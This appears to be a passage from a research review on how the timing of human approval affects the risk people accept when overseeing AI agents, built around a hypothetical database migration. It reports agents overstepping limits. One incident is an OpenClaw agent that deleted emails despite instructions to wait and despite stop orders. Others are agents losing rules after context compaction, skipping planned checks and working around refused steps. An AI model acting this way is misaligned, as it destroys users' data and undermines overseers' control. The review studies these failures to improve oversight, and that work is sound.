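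No experiment appears to have tested accountability and delay together. The Norwegian participants who never learned the result took no more risk than the others, which suggests that the prospect of private regret was not making people more cautious. But none of the participants had to explain their choices to anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about public blame.

In *Paternalism and Deliberation* (Grossmann, 2025), participants set a cap on how much risk another person could take in a high-stakes game, which is closer to a standing rule. That person decided either on the spot or after a day, and the extra day made no difference to the cap. But the wait also gave the other person time to think, so the experiment didn't test whether people set looser caps when they set them further in advance.

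### When nobody states the odds

Economists call uncertainty ambiguous when the probabilities are unknown. In *Delayed risk in individual and social decisions*, Özgümüs, Rau and Trautmann (2024) tested whether delay changes how people respond to ambiguity. The design and figures below come from an earlier version in Özgümüs (2021), *Five Essays on Experimental Economics*.

The 264 participants could win money by drawing a coloured chip from a box of 100. One box held ten chips in each of ten colours. The other could hold the same colours in any mixture. Before hearing what the colours were for, participants picked eight of them for a €10 prize and two for a €40 prize. With the first box, they had an 80% chance of €10 or a 20% chance of €40, both worth €8 on average.

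Participants then stated the most they would pay for each lottery, under rules that gave them no reason to overstate or understate it. Half drew their chip at the end of that session and half at a second session two weeks later, when everyone collected their winnings.

| Lottery | Average bid, draw the same day | Average bid, draw in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Eight colours, €10, known box | €6.32 | €5.94 |
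| Two colours, €40, known box | €5.06 | €4.80 |
| Eight colours, €10, unknown box | €4.79 | €4.58 |
| Two colours, €40, unknown box | €3.68 | €3.84 |

The thesis lists €5.49 for the delayed bid in the first row, but its reported differences imply €5.94, so two digits were probably swapped.

Delay did not make people value the lotteries more in general. Three of the four average bids were lower with the later draw, and a rough calculation suggests that all four changes could easily be chance. People were deciding for themselves here, yet the result resembles the Norwegian one. Both experiments kept the payment date fixed, whereas in Atlanta and Trento the payment was delayed too. Delaying the payment may therefore matter more than delaying the result, although two weeks is also a short delay by the standards of this research.

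People disliked the unknown box at both dates. On the same day, they bid €1.52 less for the €10 lottery when they didn't know the mixture, and €1.38 less for the €40 lottery. With a two-week wait, the gaps were €1.36 and €0.96. The thesis reports no significant effect of delay on this dislike of ambiguity. The abstract of the 2024 article, however, states that the dislike weakened for the long shot.

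Both versions report that, with the unknown box, the long shot became more attractive relative to the likelier prize when the draw was later. In the thesis, this result is only marginally significant in the simplest analysis and clearer once the researchers adjust for other factors. Two earlier studies, by Onay and colleagues and by Liu and Öncüler, found that delay may reduce people's dislike of ambiguity. Özgümüs points out that these studies delayed the payment as well as the draw, so impatience could have affected their results.

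In the migration, a reviewer who does not know how likely the agent is to damage the records should be more cautious to begin with than one who knows that the chance is 12%. Xu summarises evidence that people avoid ambiguity when a loss is unlikely, and reports the same pattern when they decide about losses for someone else.

If delay did weaken that caution, the consequences could be worse than with known odds. Suppose the true chance of failure is 12%, and the reviewer thinks it is somewhere between 5% and 20%. On Friday night they act as if it were the midpoint, 12.5%, and refuse. On Monday they lean towards the optimistic end, treat it as 8%, and approve, because that is below the break-even point of 9.1%. They have then accepted a losing bet, which distance could not make a risk-averse reviewer do at known odds in Eisenbach and Schmalz's anxiety model. These numbers are invented, and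 the experiment with the boxes gives no sign of a change that large.

### Trusting someone who acts later

Some of the reviewer's uncertainty is about what people will do. An engineer who promises on Monday to test the backup may have lost interest by Thursday. Özgümüs and colleagues included a game about this kind of risk. One player had €6 and could send any part of it to a second player. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the second player decided how much to send back, either in the same session or two weeks later.

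Second players who decided later returned €4.44 on average, compared with €5.89 for those who decided in the same session. For every euro sent, first players got back about €1.27 without the delay and €0.92 with it, so trusting someone went from a profit to a small loss.

First players expected second players to return less with the delay, but underestimated how much less. They sent €4.04 with the delay and €4.26 without it, which is not a statistically significant difference. According to the abstract of the 2024 article, the delay lowered trust, but in the earlier version the clear changes are in what first players expected and what second players returned. Özgümüs also cites an experiment by Ederer and Schneider in which delay did not affect how often people trusted each other.

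An AI agent has no gratitude that could fade between approval and execution, so the result applies mainly to the people around it. If the plan depends on colleagues doing their part later, a reviewer has reason to be more careful about approving it early. The first players' behaviour suggests that the reviewer would adjust too little.

### The combination that reviewers face

No experiment combines these conditions. The Norwegian participants decided for someone else, but they knew the odds and were not accountable to anyone. The people drawing chips didn't always know the odds, but they decided for themselves. Mayiwar's professionals decided for others in realistic settings, but without a delay and with nothing at stake.

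The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody seems to have varied the execution delay for people deciding on behalf of others. Nikolov varied it in Morogoro, but for people investing for themselves. The evidence also doesn't cover large losses. The worst outcome for the Norwegian strangers was receiving no bonus, whereas a company whose customer records are damaged ends up far worse off than if the reviewer had refused the plan.

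## How does a plan with many steps differ from a single bet?

Most of the experiments so far asked people about a single coin flip, die roll or lottery. A database migration has many steps, and somebody can often stop the agent between them. The agent might copy the tables, convert the dates, compare the totals, connect the website to the new database and then delete the old one. A reviewer may therefore approve more in advance than at the last minute without being more willing to take risks. The approval may also cover less of what the agent ends up doing than the reviewer thinks.

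### Ten small risks

Suppose the migration has ten steps, and each independently has a 2% chance of damaging the customer records. The chance that all ten go well is 0.98^10, or 81.7%, so the chance that at least one step damages the records is 18.3%. If the same fault would cause damage at several steps, the overall chance of damage is lower.

A reviewer who approves the ten steps one at a time sees only a 2% risk at each step, and may weigh it against the full benefit of the new database. If the gain is 10 units and the loss is 100, each step appears to be worth 9.8 − 2 = 7.8 units, so the reviewer approves all ten. But the company gains the 10 units only once. The whole plan is worth 8.2 − 18.3 = −10.1 units, so a reviewer who worked out the total would refuse it.

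A reviewer who does this arithmetic correctly may still give different answers at different points in the plan. With four steps left, the remaining chance of harm is 7.8%, and continuing is worth about 1.5 units more than stopping, if nothing is lost by stopping. With five steps left, continuing is slightly worse than stopping. The reviewer should therefore refuse the plan on Monday but allow the seventh step if a colleague has already let the agent get that far.

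Asking a reviewer to approve steps one at a time can also make them stricter. Deleting the old database is risky and has little benefit on its own, so a reviewer might hesitate to approve it by itself but accept it as the last step of a plan for a faster system.

### Gambles judged together

People often take more risk when they consider several gambles together. In 1997, Gneezy and Potters gave participants a new sum of money in each of nine rounds and asked how much to bet. Participants had a one-in-three chance of winning 2.5 times their stake, and otherwise lost it. Those who chose their bets and saw the results three rounds at a time bet more than those who did so every round.

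The usual explanation is myopic loss aversion. People who judge results one at a time see more losses, and losses weigh on them more than gains do. A single bet loses two times out of three, but someone who makes three equal bets ends up behind only if all three lose, which happens 30% of the time.

In 2017, Beshears and colleagues found no such effect with more realistic investments. Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger ran a much larger test, with 2,245 students in the Netherlands and Austria, for *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking* (2024). They varied the size of the returns, the number of rounds and whether winnings carried over to the next round.

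In all six versions, students who decided for three rounds at a time invested more, by 0.27 to 0.45 standard deviations. In the most realistic version, the investment gained 25% or lost 10% in each of 30 rounds, and these students invested 12 percentage points more of their balance. The experiment was large and preregistered, so it is stronger evidence than most research on delay. However, all the bets were favourable on average.

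The way a series of risks is described can affect whether people accept it. In 1992, Redelmeier and Tversky asked students whether they would play a gamble five times, with an even chance each time of winning $2,000 or losing $500. According to *Myopic loss aversion*, 63% accepted. Another group saw the same five plays as a single list of possible totals, including a 3% chance of losing $2,500, and 83% accepted. Overseers might similarly be more likely to approve an agent's plan if it summarises the likely results of the whole plan than if it lists a risk beside each step.

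People who decide for three rounds at a time commit themselves for longer and also see their results less often. Langer and Weber (2008), in *Does commitment or feedback influence myopic loss aversion?*, varied the two separately. The length of the commitment had a substantial effect and the frequency of results a much smaller one, although the effect of each depended on the other. If this applies to reviewers, they might give binding approval to a whole plan more readily than they would approve each step separately, even if the agent started immediately.

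### When the loss is rare and large

The bets in these experiments lost often but paid large amounts when they won. An agent's plan usually has the opposite pattern, with a likely modest gain and a small chance of serious harm. In *Myopic prospect theory vs. myopic loss aversion*, Langer and Weber predicted that people would find a series of some gambles more attractive if they judged the gambles one at a time rather than as a whole, and their experiments supported this.

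*Myopic risk-seeking* (Haisley, Mostafa and Loewenstein, 2008) describes one of these gambles, with a 90% chance of winning $15 and a 10% chance of losing $100. People found it more attractive one play at a time than three plays together. Haisley and colleagues explain that people don't enjoy a larger total gain in proportion to its size, but they strongly dislike the higher chance of ending up with a loss.

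| Gamble | Chance of ending behind, one play | Chance of ending behind, three plays | More attractive when judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-three chance of winning 2.5 times the stake | 67% | 30% | Together |
| 90% chance of $15, 10% chance of losing $100 | 10% | 27% | One at a time |
| Migration: 88% chance of 10 units, 12% chance of losing 100 | 12% | 32% | Not tested |

The migration is much closer to the second gamble than to the first. A reviewer who approved three such migrations at once might therefore be more cautious than one who approved them separately. A reviewer could also be more cautious when approving a standing rule, which covers many similar actions, than when approving each action separately.

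Haisley and colleagues also found that people can spend too freely when they consider small costs one at a time. The researchers paid 122 travellers at a Pittsburgh bus station $5 for completing a survey, then offered them $1 lottery tickets, on which buyers lose an average of about 47 cents each. People who made five separate decisions bought more than twice as many tickets as people who decided once how many to buy. When the only choice was five tickets or none, 87% bought none. An agent that asks for a dollar at a time might likewise spend more than its user would have agreed to in advance.

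### Learning the result in stages

A ten-step migration differs from ten separate gambles because the gain comes only at the end and one serious failure can ruin the whole plan. Epper and Fehr-Duda model risks like this, where each stage either ends in the worst result or leads to the next. In their model of probability weighting, people are less willing to take a risk when they learn its result in stages than when they learn it all at once. If the stages are equal, willingness falls as the number of stages rises.

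The earlier formula for the weights gives a rough estimate of the difference. A reviewer who thinks only about the final result gives the 81.7% chance of success a weight of 0.70. A reviewer who thinks about ten separate steps gives each step's 98% chance a weight of 0.924, and multiplying the ten weights gives only 0.45. This calculation assumes that no one cancels the migration.

This prediction differs from the result for the $15 gamble because three such gambles can lose $100 three times, whereas the model's plan can fail only once. It is also untested for a plan approved on Monday. Epper and Fehr-Duda list six experiments, including Gneezy and Potters's, in which people took more risk when they judged a series as a whole, but they know of none in which the risks themselves were delayed.

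Reviewers who approve a whole plan on Monday therefore decide earlier than those who approve each step on Friday night, and they also judge all the steps together. If reviewers were more lenient on Monday, the cause might be that they judged the steps together rather than that they decided earlier.

### What a chance to stop is worth

Return to the migration with a 12% chance of failure overall. If Monday's approval is binding, it is worth

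8.8 − 12 = −3.2 units.

Now suppose that somebody will test the backup and rehearse the migration on Wednesday. The test costs nothing, catches half of the cases that would have failed, and never stops a migration that would have worked. The company cancels in those cases and keeps its old database, so the chance of damage falls to 6%. The approval is now worth

8.8 − 6 = +2.8 units.

Granting the revocable approval is therefore reasonable even for a reviewer who would refuse a binding one, provided the test takes place.

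The test needs to catch only 27% of the failures for approval to break even. False alarms matter too, because each one stops a migration that would have worked. If the test catches half of the failures, approval is worthwhile as long as false alarms stop fewer than 32% of the migrations that would have worked.

It is harder to predict whether anybody will carry out the test. People may do less when the time comes than others expected, as in the trust game with a two-week delay. The test is also useless if the reviewer sees a bad result and lets the migration run anyway, just as many of the currency traders carried on when they reached their own limits.

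If the agent will start on Friday unless someone cancels, approval is worthwhile only if the test has at least a 53% chance of taking place. The reviewer can avoid this problem by letting the agent start only if the migration has passed the test.

| Chance that the test takes place | Value if the agent starts unless someone cancels | Value if the agent starts only after a passed test |
|---|---|---|
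| 100% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 50% | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| 20% | −2.0 | 0.6 |
| 0% | −3.2 | 0 |

In this example the condition never does worse, because if the test is forgotten, the company keeps its old database instead of running an unchecked migration. For a safer plan, the condition would never do better. With a 5% chance of failure, the migration is worth 4.5 units without a test and 7.0 with one. If the test takes place half the time, letting the agent start unless someone cancels is worth about 5.8 units, and requiring a passed test is worth only 3.5. Such a condition therefore suits a plan that the reviewer would refuse without the test.

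### What can change before Friday

Some changes come from outside the plan. A colleague may add a column to the old database on Thursday, or the supplier may change how the new one stores dates. The reviewer's risk estimate, which was reasonable on Monday, would then be out of date by Friday. When an agent starts immediately, there is little time for such changes, although the system could still change during a 36-hour run.

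The agent may also make choices that the plan did not settle. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such choices in software work in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* Some of their cases come from real sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. In one example, an agent's plan to clean up after a session risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep. They also mention leaving out incomplete records, which can change what an analysis describes. An agent might leave out such records during a migration, though the reviewer who approved the step "copy customer records" would never have agreed to lose any.

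Testing the software doesn't always reveal these departures. For another part of the benchmark, Sun and colleagues altered programs so that they no longer did what their documentation described but still passed all their existing tests. A company could likewise run its usual tests on Saturday, see no errors and still have a different system from the one the reviewer approved. The researchers made their changes deliberately, so these cases don't show how often agents cause such problems.

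### An instruction that disappeared

In February 2026, Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of superintelligence alignment and safety research, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting messages anyway. Her posts, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, include a screenshot in which she tells it to stop three times from her phone between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. It continued, and she finally ran to the computer it was using.

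The same instruction had worked on Yue's small test inbox. An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches that limit, the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the summary lost her instruction.

The incident shows that the limits on an agent's permission can be lost while it is working, and that being able to order a stop helps only if the order reaches the agent and works. A reviewer who counts on being able to cancel from home on Friday night should find out beforehand whether that is possible. The incident doesn't show a reviewer accepting more risk in advance, because Yue had not approved the deletions.

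In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with a simulated inbox. They told an agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told, then let the conversation grow until the software compacted it. They ran the task 20 times and resumed each run with five differently worded messages, such as "continue", none of which authorised deletions.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 resulting sessions. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13. The 100 sessions are not fully independent, because they come from only 20 runs, and the experiment used a single model. Still, the result supports Yue's explanation and suggests that a reminder makes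 deletions less common but doesn't prevent them all.

Wang and colleagues also inserted 15 kinds of instruction into long conversations and found that summaries kept only 17% of the instructions on average. But on one set of conversations, summaries kept about 90% when the conversation was a tenth as long as in the main tests. An instruction that worked in a short trial may therefore fail in the full-size job, as it did for Yue.

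More capable models lose instructions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

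Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can reread its own files to recover the goal and its progress, but a rule the user typed into the conversation may exist nowhere else. For two of the models, how early the software compacted the conversation made little difference to task performance. A reviewer who looks only at the finished work might therefore never learn that the agent had lost a rule.

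### When to ask again

A condition is safest when it is kept outside the conversation. When Wang and colleagues stored instructions separately and added them back after each summary, more than 90% survived, and models then followed them in 93% to 96% of tests. That is a large improvement, but the remaining failures would be serious if the action were deleting a database. Yan points out that writing an instruction down does not necessarily enforce it. For the migration, the company could withhold the agent's permission to delete anything until the backup test has passed, so that the agent could not break the condition even if it forgot it.

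Conditions on an approval protect only against changes that someone anticipated. An expiry date also protects against unanticipated changes, because someone has to review the plan again. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that something happens which would have changed the reviewer's decision. The chance that Monday's approval is out of date is then about 4% by Friday night and about 60% after three months. The 1% is invented, but under any similar assumption, an expiry date matters much more for a standing rule that applies for months than for a plan that runs the same week.

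Renewing approval makes most sense just before an irreversible step. In the migration, the agent can copy and convert the records while the old database stays intact, and most mistakes up to that point only cause delay. The reviewer could approve those steps on Monday and decide about the deletion once the agent has finished copying and the staff have compared the totals. The reviewer would then make one further decision instead of nine or ten, and would make it shortly before the deletion. If a longer gap between approval and action does make reviewers bolder, it would have little effect on the step that matters most.

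But by then the reviewer may be reluctant to stop, especially if the agent has already damaged some records. It would help to agree on Monday what result would stop the deletion, and to store that limit where the reviewer can't quietly raise it on Friday.

Each additional prompt takes time, but making decisions in advance saved little of it in Yan's experiment, where people supervised a simulated day of 18 actions. Writing four standing rules at the start reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. People who wrote rules took 129 seconds in total, including the writing, compared with 142 seconds for those who approved every action, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Yan expects the saving to grow with longer use because people write the rules only once. Rules that expired every week would cancel some of that saving.

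So it matters which actions trigger a new request for approval. If a unit is worth $1,000, a second look that catches half of the migration's failures saves the company $6,000 on average, far more than a few minutes of the reviewer's time costs. For a file edit with a 1% chance of causing $100 of damage, the same second look would save 50 cents on average, so asking about every such edit would cost more than it saved.

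Yan suggests narrower rules with one-time exceptions. For reversible actions, Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. A countdown lets the action go ahead when nobody is watching, so it suits actions the user would be content to leave unchecked. If the user doesn't respond to a request to delete the old database, the agent should treat that as a refusal.

Asking for approval often can also make each request less useful. Yan cites research suggesting that further prompts may protect people less once they are tired of giving consent. A reviewer who has clicked through forty requests that evening may catch none of the migration's failures, and the migration is worth approving only if the second look catches at least 27% of them.

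## What have studies of people supervising AI agents found?

No study of people supervising agents appears to have varied only the wait between approving an action and the agent carrying it out. Researchers have instead varied who makes the decision, how a plan looks on the screen, and at what point in a task the agent asks. Yan's experiment with standing rules comes closest to comparing early and late decisions. People who wrote rules beforehand let through more actions that went beyond the agent's task, but they allowed most of these when the agent asked them, not through the rules they had written.

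### A simulated day

In August 2026, Yan recruited American adults who did not work in software and analysed the decisions of 113 of them. Each supervised an assistant through a scripted day, from the morning inbox to a trip to the airport and evening tidying up. The user's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying an unrequested $25 lounge pass. Participants saw no labels on the screen distinguishing required actions from overreach.

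One group of 34 people decided whether to allow each action. For another 44, an AI model sorted the actions beforehand, letting eight run and passing ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 first wrote four standing rules, which took about half a minute. The rules didn't cover five routine actions, such as searching the inbox, and these ran automatically.

The per-action group blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions, the automated-review group 53.9% and the standing-rules group 39.6%. After adjusting for the action and day order, Yan estimates that the per-action group blocked 20.1 percentage points more than the standing-rules group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), or about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person. The standing-rules group also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but this difference was no longer statistically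 significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the required actions go ahead.

The standing-rules group was the most likely to approve every one of the seven actions when asked about it:

| Overreach action | Approved, per-action group | Approved, automated-review group | Approved, standing-rules group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
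| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

### The rules were strict and the answers were not

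Of the 140 standing rules, 114 were "ask" rules. Under these, people were prompted to approve or reject 199 of the 245 overreaching actions (seven for each of 35 people), and they approved 133 of those 199. The ten "allow" rules let another 15 through, and the 16 "never" rules blocked 31.

Where people had set rules in advance, those rules blocked two-thirds of the overreach, slightly more than the 60% that the per-action group refused. The two-thirds figure is based on only 26 rules, however. If the standing-rules group had answered its prompts the way the per-action group did, it would have blocked about 61% of the overreach overall, and there would have been no gap between the groups.

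Deletion was an exception. Yan's totals imply that five people allowed all deletions in advance and only one forbade them. The five may have been thinking of junk mail, since one of the examples they had judged beforehand involved clearing out obvious junk. But allowing all deletions also let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Yan's experiment doesn't show why people approved so much when asked. The number of prompts probably isn't the reason, because the automated-review group saw almost as many (10.0 against 10.9) and approved far less. Haste also seems unlikely, because the standing-rules group spent about nine seconds on each prompt and the per-action group about eight. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the dangerous cases, but the experiment didn't test this.

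People who wrote "never" for private information weren't asked about the bank transactions, so those who were asked may have been more permissive. This can't account for the whole difference, because even when automatic decisions are counted, 60% of the overreach went ahead in the standing-rules group, compared with 40% in the per-action group.

### The same people, earlier and later

Before the simulated day began, all participants judged eight short examples by choosing "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never". In one, an assistant decides to read the user's private messages to fill in some details. Six of the seven overreach actions had a counterpart among these examples, so people's earlier answers can be compared with what they did when the request came.

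In the standing-rules group, 56 prompts concerned an action whose counterpart the person had earlier marked "Never". People approved 24 of the 56 (43%), and 17 of the 35 people did so at least once. In these cases people were stricter when they set the rule than when they answered the prompt, which is the opposite of the concern that people approve things in advance that they would refuse later. In Lublin, people likewise took slightly more risk just before the draw than they had four weeks earlier.

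People's earlier answers partly predicted their later approvals. When they had not said "Never" beforehand, they approved about 70% of the prompts for the same six actions, as calculated from Yan's counts.

However, someone who has said "Never" can only change by becoming more lenient, and Yan doesn't report how often people said "Do it automatically" and then refused. If people's answers vary by chance from one occasion to the next, some would change in each direction, and counting only the changes from "Never" would make it look as though people had become more lenient. The questions also differed, since the example was about "an optional add-on or pass" and the prompt named $12 travel insurance. And the prompt only let people allow or deny, so those who had chosen "Never" over "Ask me first" no longer had that middle option.

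People's rules also only partly matched their earlier answers. In 22 cases, a person had marked both examples in a category "Never" or both "Do it automatically", but the person set the matching rule in only 11 of those cases.

Sessions took about 11 minutes on average, so a rule came only minutes before the action it covered, compared with four and a half days for the migration. If distance in time makes people bolder only after days or weeks, this experiment could not have detected the effect. The groups also differed in much more than timing, because a rule covers a whole class of actions that the person has not yet seen, while a prompt describes a single action. Yan presents the experiment as a comparison of complete designs. No real money or messages were at stake.

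Another doubt is that not all participants were assigned at random. Yan later recruited people for the standing-rules group alone, and these recruits make up 19 of its 35 members. Among the 94 people who were randomly assigned, the standing-rules group still blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the per-action group (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2). The late recruits therefore did not create the difference, although this check relies on only 16 people who wrote rules.

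### Plans that look right

Approving a plan takes more scrutiny than answering a prompt about travel insurance, because a plan can read well and still be wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as paying off a $12,000 credit card debt from a savings account. An agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, now several generations old, wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation.

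In the study by He and colleagues, some participants could edit the plan, and others had to take it as written. Separately, some could check and correct each action, and others had to accept whatever the agent did. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct result. Their trust counted as well calibrated if they trusted a plan of the highest quality or distrusted a flawed one.

He and colleagues expected that working on a plan would make people more critical of it, much as debugging does. Taking part helped people repair flawed plans and wrong actions, and could improve results. But it did not make their trust better calibrated, and the researchers suspect that plausible plans misled them. The flaws could be hard to see. For example, the agent turned each main step into a single action, so a step that called for two actions could lose one. Taking part was also tiring, lowered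 people's confidence in their decisions and sometimes made a plan worse.

The result is harder to interpret because the three tasks that people in a pilot study had rated riskiest all came with flawed plans, and the three rated safest all came with correct ones. Someone who distrusted the credit card plan might have spotted the flaw or might have been nervous about $12,000. Planning and execution took place in the same session for everyone, so the experiment did not test the effect of a delay between them.

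Misplaced trust also differs from risk tolerance, because a reviewer who underestimates the chance of failure may approve the migration whether they review it well before execution or just before it.

A better display might help. Felder and colleagues asked 16 developers to plan two new features for a bookmark manager they had never seen, one with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Waypoint lists the assumptions behind a plan, the evidence for each, and the checks that the agent has to pass along the way.

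Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it. Developers requested tests or other evidence 20 times with Waypoint and 6 times without it, and they corrected or added to the software's requirements 15 times with it and 7 times without. But seven of the 32 sessions contained no requests or comments.

After using Waypoint, developers were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan on its own (3.88 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.38), but they did no better on a quiz about the plan and the code. The quiz had three questions, which may have been too few to detect a gain in understanding. Alternatively, a well-organised plan may make people more willing to approve it than their understanding justifies. In either case, the layout of a plan can change how willing people are to approve it, even when the timing of the approval stays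 the same.

### What agents did with the accepted plans

Felder and colleagues then had agents carry out all 32 plans without supervision. Every finished program passed the researchers' tests of the required features, but one lacked the planned web and mobile parts because the agent had stopped after the server work.

The researchers picked out 51 requests that developers had made during review and that were in the accepted plans. The agents fulfilled 31 of 33 with Waypoint but only 11 of 18 in the ordinary mode. Six of the seven they missed in the ordinary mode were about planned tests, a final verification or delivering the work in small stages. One developer, for instance, had asked the agent to compare the result with every requirement at the end, but it finished without doing so.

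The numbers are small, and the two sets of requests were not alike. But the pattern matters for the migration, because a cautious reviewer would add a check to the plan on Monday, such as having the agent compare the totals before it deletes the old database. The reviewer can't assume that the agent will do the check just because it is in the plan.

### What an approval rate can tell

Engineers at the software company Atlassian tried HULA, an agent system that plans a programming task and then writes the code. According to *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (2024), HULA produced plans for 527 tasks, and engineers approved 433 of them, or 82%. HULA wrote code for 376 tasks. Engineers proposed adding the code from 95 of those tasks to the company's software, and the code from 56 was added.

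Engineers could drop the work at any stage after approving one of these plans, and usually did, which may be one reason they approved so many. In interviews before the Waypoint experiment, five of the ten practitioners told Felder and colleagues that they had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often thinking that they could undo the result or would inspect it afterwards. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then went through the code line by line.

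Reviewing a plan lightly and inspecting the result later is reasonable when a mistake does no harm before the inspection. A programmer can throw away bad code, but by the time a company finds damaged customer records, the damage has already hurt the company. A habit of light plan review that works well for new code could therefore do harm in a migration.

Approval rates for single actions can be even higher. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code and link it to approval fatigue.

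People who approve 93% of requests may still be paying attention. Yan's per-action group approved 94% of the required actions and 40% of the overreach. If only 2% of an agent's requests were overreach, the same people would approve 93% of all requests while still refusing 60% of the overreach. Judging reviewers by their approval rate requires knowing how many of the requests deserved approval, and the published rates don't include that.

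### Watching the agent work

Someone who approves a plan early can still protect the company by watching the agent carry it out, but developers seem to do this rarely. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. Most never actively followed the agent's reasoning while it worked, and the others only glanced at it. Several noticed problems through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

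Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was partly because the developers gave agents small jobs that finished quickly, which left little to watch. The same people might behave differently during a 36-hour run, though they could hardly watch all of it.

When they reviewed finished work, several developers treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. "I just look at the plan," one said, adding that what the agent did in between didn't interest them. Checking a plan is much quicker than checking code, but it works only if the agent followed the plan. Agents don't always do so, as the requests they missed in the Waypoint experiment show. Another developer, however, read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that depended on knowing how the code worked.

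Salerno and colleagues found more active supervision a year later. They interviewed 18 practitioners and then ran a survey, in which 107 people answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, 52% said they checked the result at the end, and 40% said they let agents run with little monitoring. People could choose more than one answer. Someone who steps in "when necessary" may still miss most of what an agent does.

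If nobody watches on Friday night, Monday's approval is the last human decision before the records change. If a developer approves a plan believing it describes the work, and later checks the work by rereading the plan, that check in effect relies on the same decision as the approval.

Stepping in doesn't always have the intended effect either. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests from Codex while fixing a fault. Codex eventually stopped asking and continued another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A reviewer who refuses a step in advance therefore needs to make clear whether they are ruling out only that command or anything with the same effect.

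### Tired reviewers and hurried ones

People review prompts less carefully when they get them often. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher, since people don't always notice or admit such a change. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said that after many similar requests "I stopped caring". Someone interviewed by Felder and colleagues had got into the habit of pressing Enter repeatedly instead of discussing the plan.

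It is reasonable for people to become less careful with an agent that has proved reliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers relax approval requirements when performance data show that an agent is reliable. It also holds that people can't approve every action in a long task, so they should decide at set points chosen by the risk and by how easily the action could be reversed. But repeated approvals don't show whether an agent is reliable. Salerno and colleagues warn that they may come from habit, fatigue or a deadline, and that designers of permission systems should not treat them as a sign of what users want.

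Deadlines can make people review less carefully. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues, with three hours left to deliver some work, said they would only test the result and ship it, without reading anything. Another often approved requests without much thought when in a rush. In the Monday and Friday example, the reviewer has time to read the plan on Monday, but by eleven on Friday night colleagues are waiting and the migration has to finish before customers return. Even if a nearby risk does make people more nervous, the hurry could make them more lenient, so a company that moved its approvals closer to execution might end up accepting more risk.

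This is less likely for the most alarming steps. In the survey, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Almost a quarter said they would never let an agent delete anything. A tired reviewer might approve copying tables without much thought but still stop at "delete the old database". People may not act as they said they would, though, since at least a third of each group in Yan's experiment approved deleting the timesheet.

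### Where in a task to ask

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) comes closest to testing timing. Its 48 participants worked with an AI agent on multi-step tasks and confirmed its work either along the way or only at the end. Confirming along the way cut task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. An early mistake can carry into later steps and force the user to start again, so catching it sooner saves work.

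The experiment varied how much of the task the agent had finished when the user was asked. It did not compare approving a step just before execution with approving the same step days earlier. The benefit was in speed and convenience, which is not evidence that people accepted more or less risk. The experiment does support asking the reviewer again before the agent deletes the old database.

The information a reviewer sees when approving an action may matter as much as the timing of the approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) keeps the moment of confirmation fixed and examines how to organise the evidence that people receive. An action often doesn't contain the information needed to judge it. The command that deletes the old database is the same whether the agent has copied every record or left out a thousand of them. A reviewer can't know on Monday which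 it will be, but can find out on Friday night if the approval request includes the record count.

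## What experiment would show whether reviewers accept more risk in advance?

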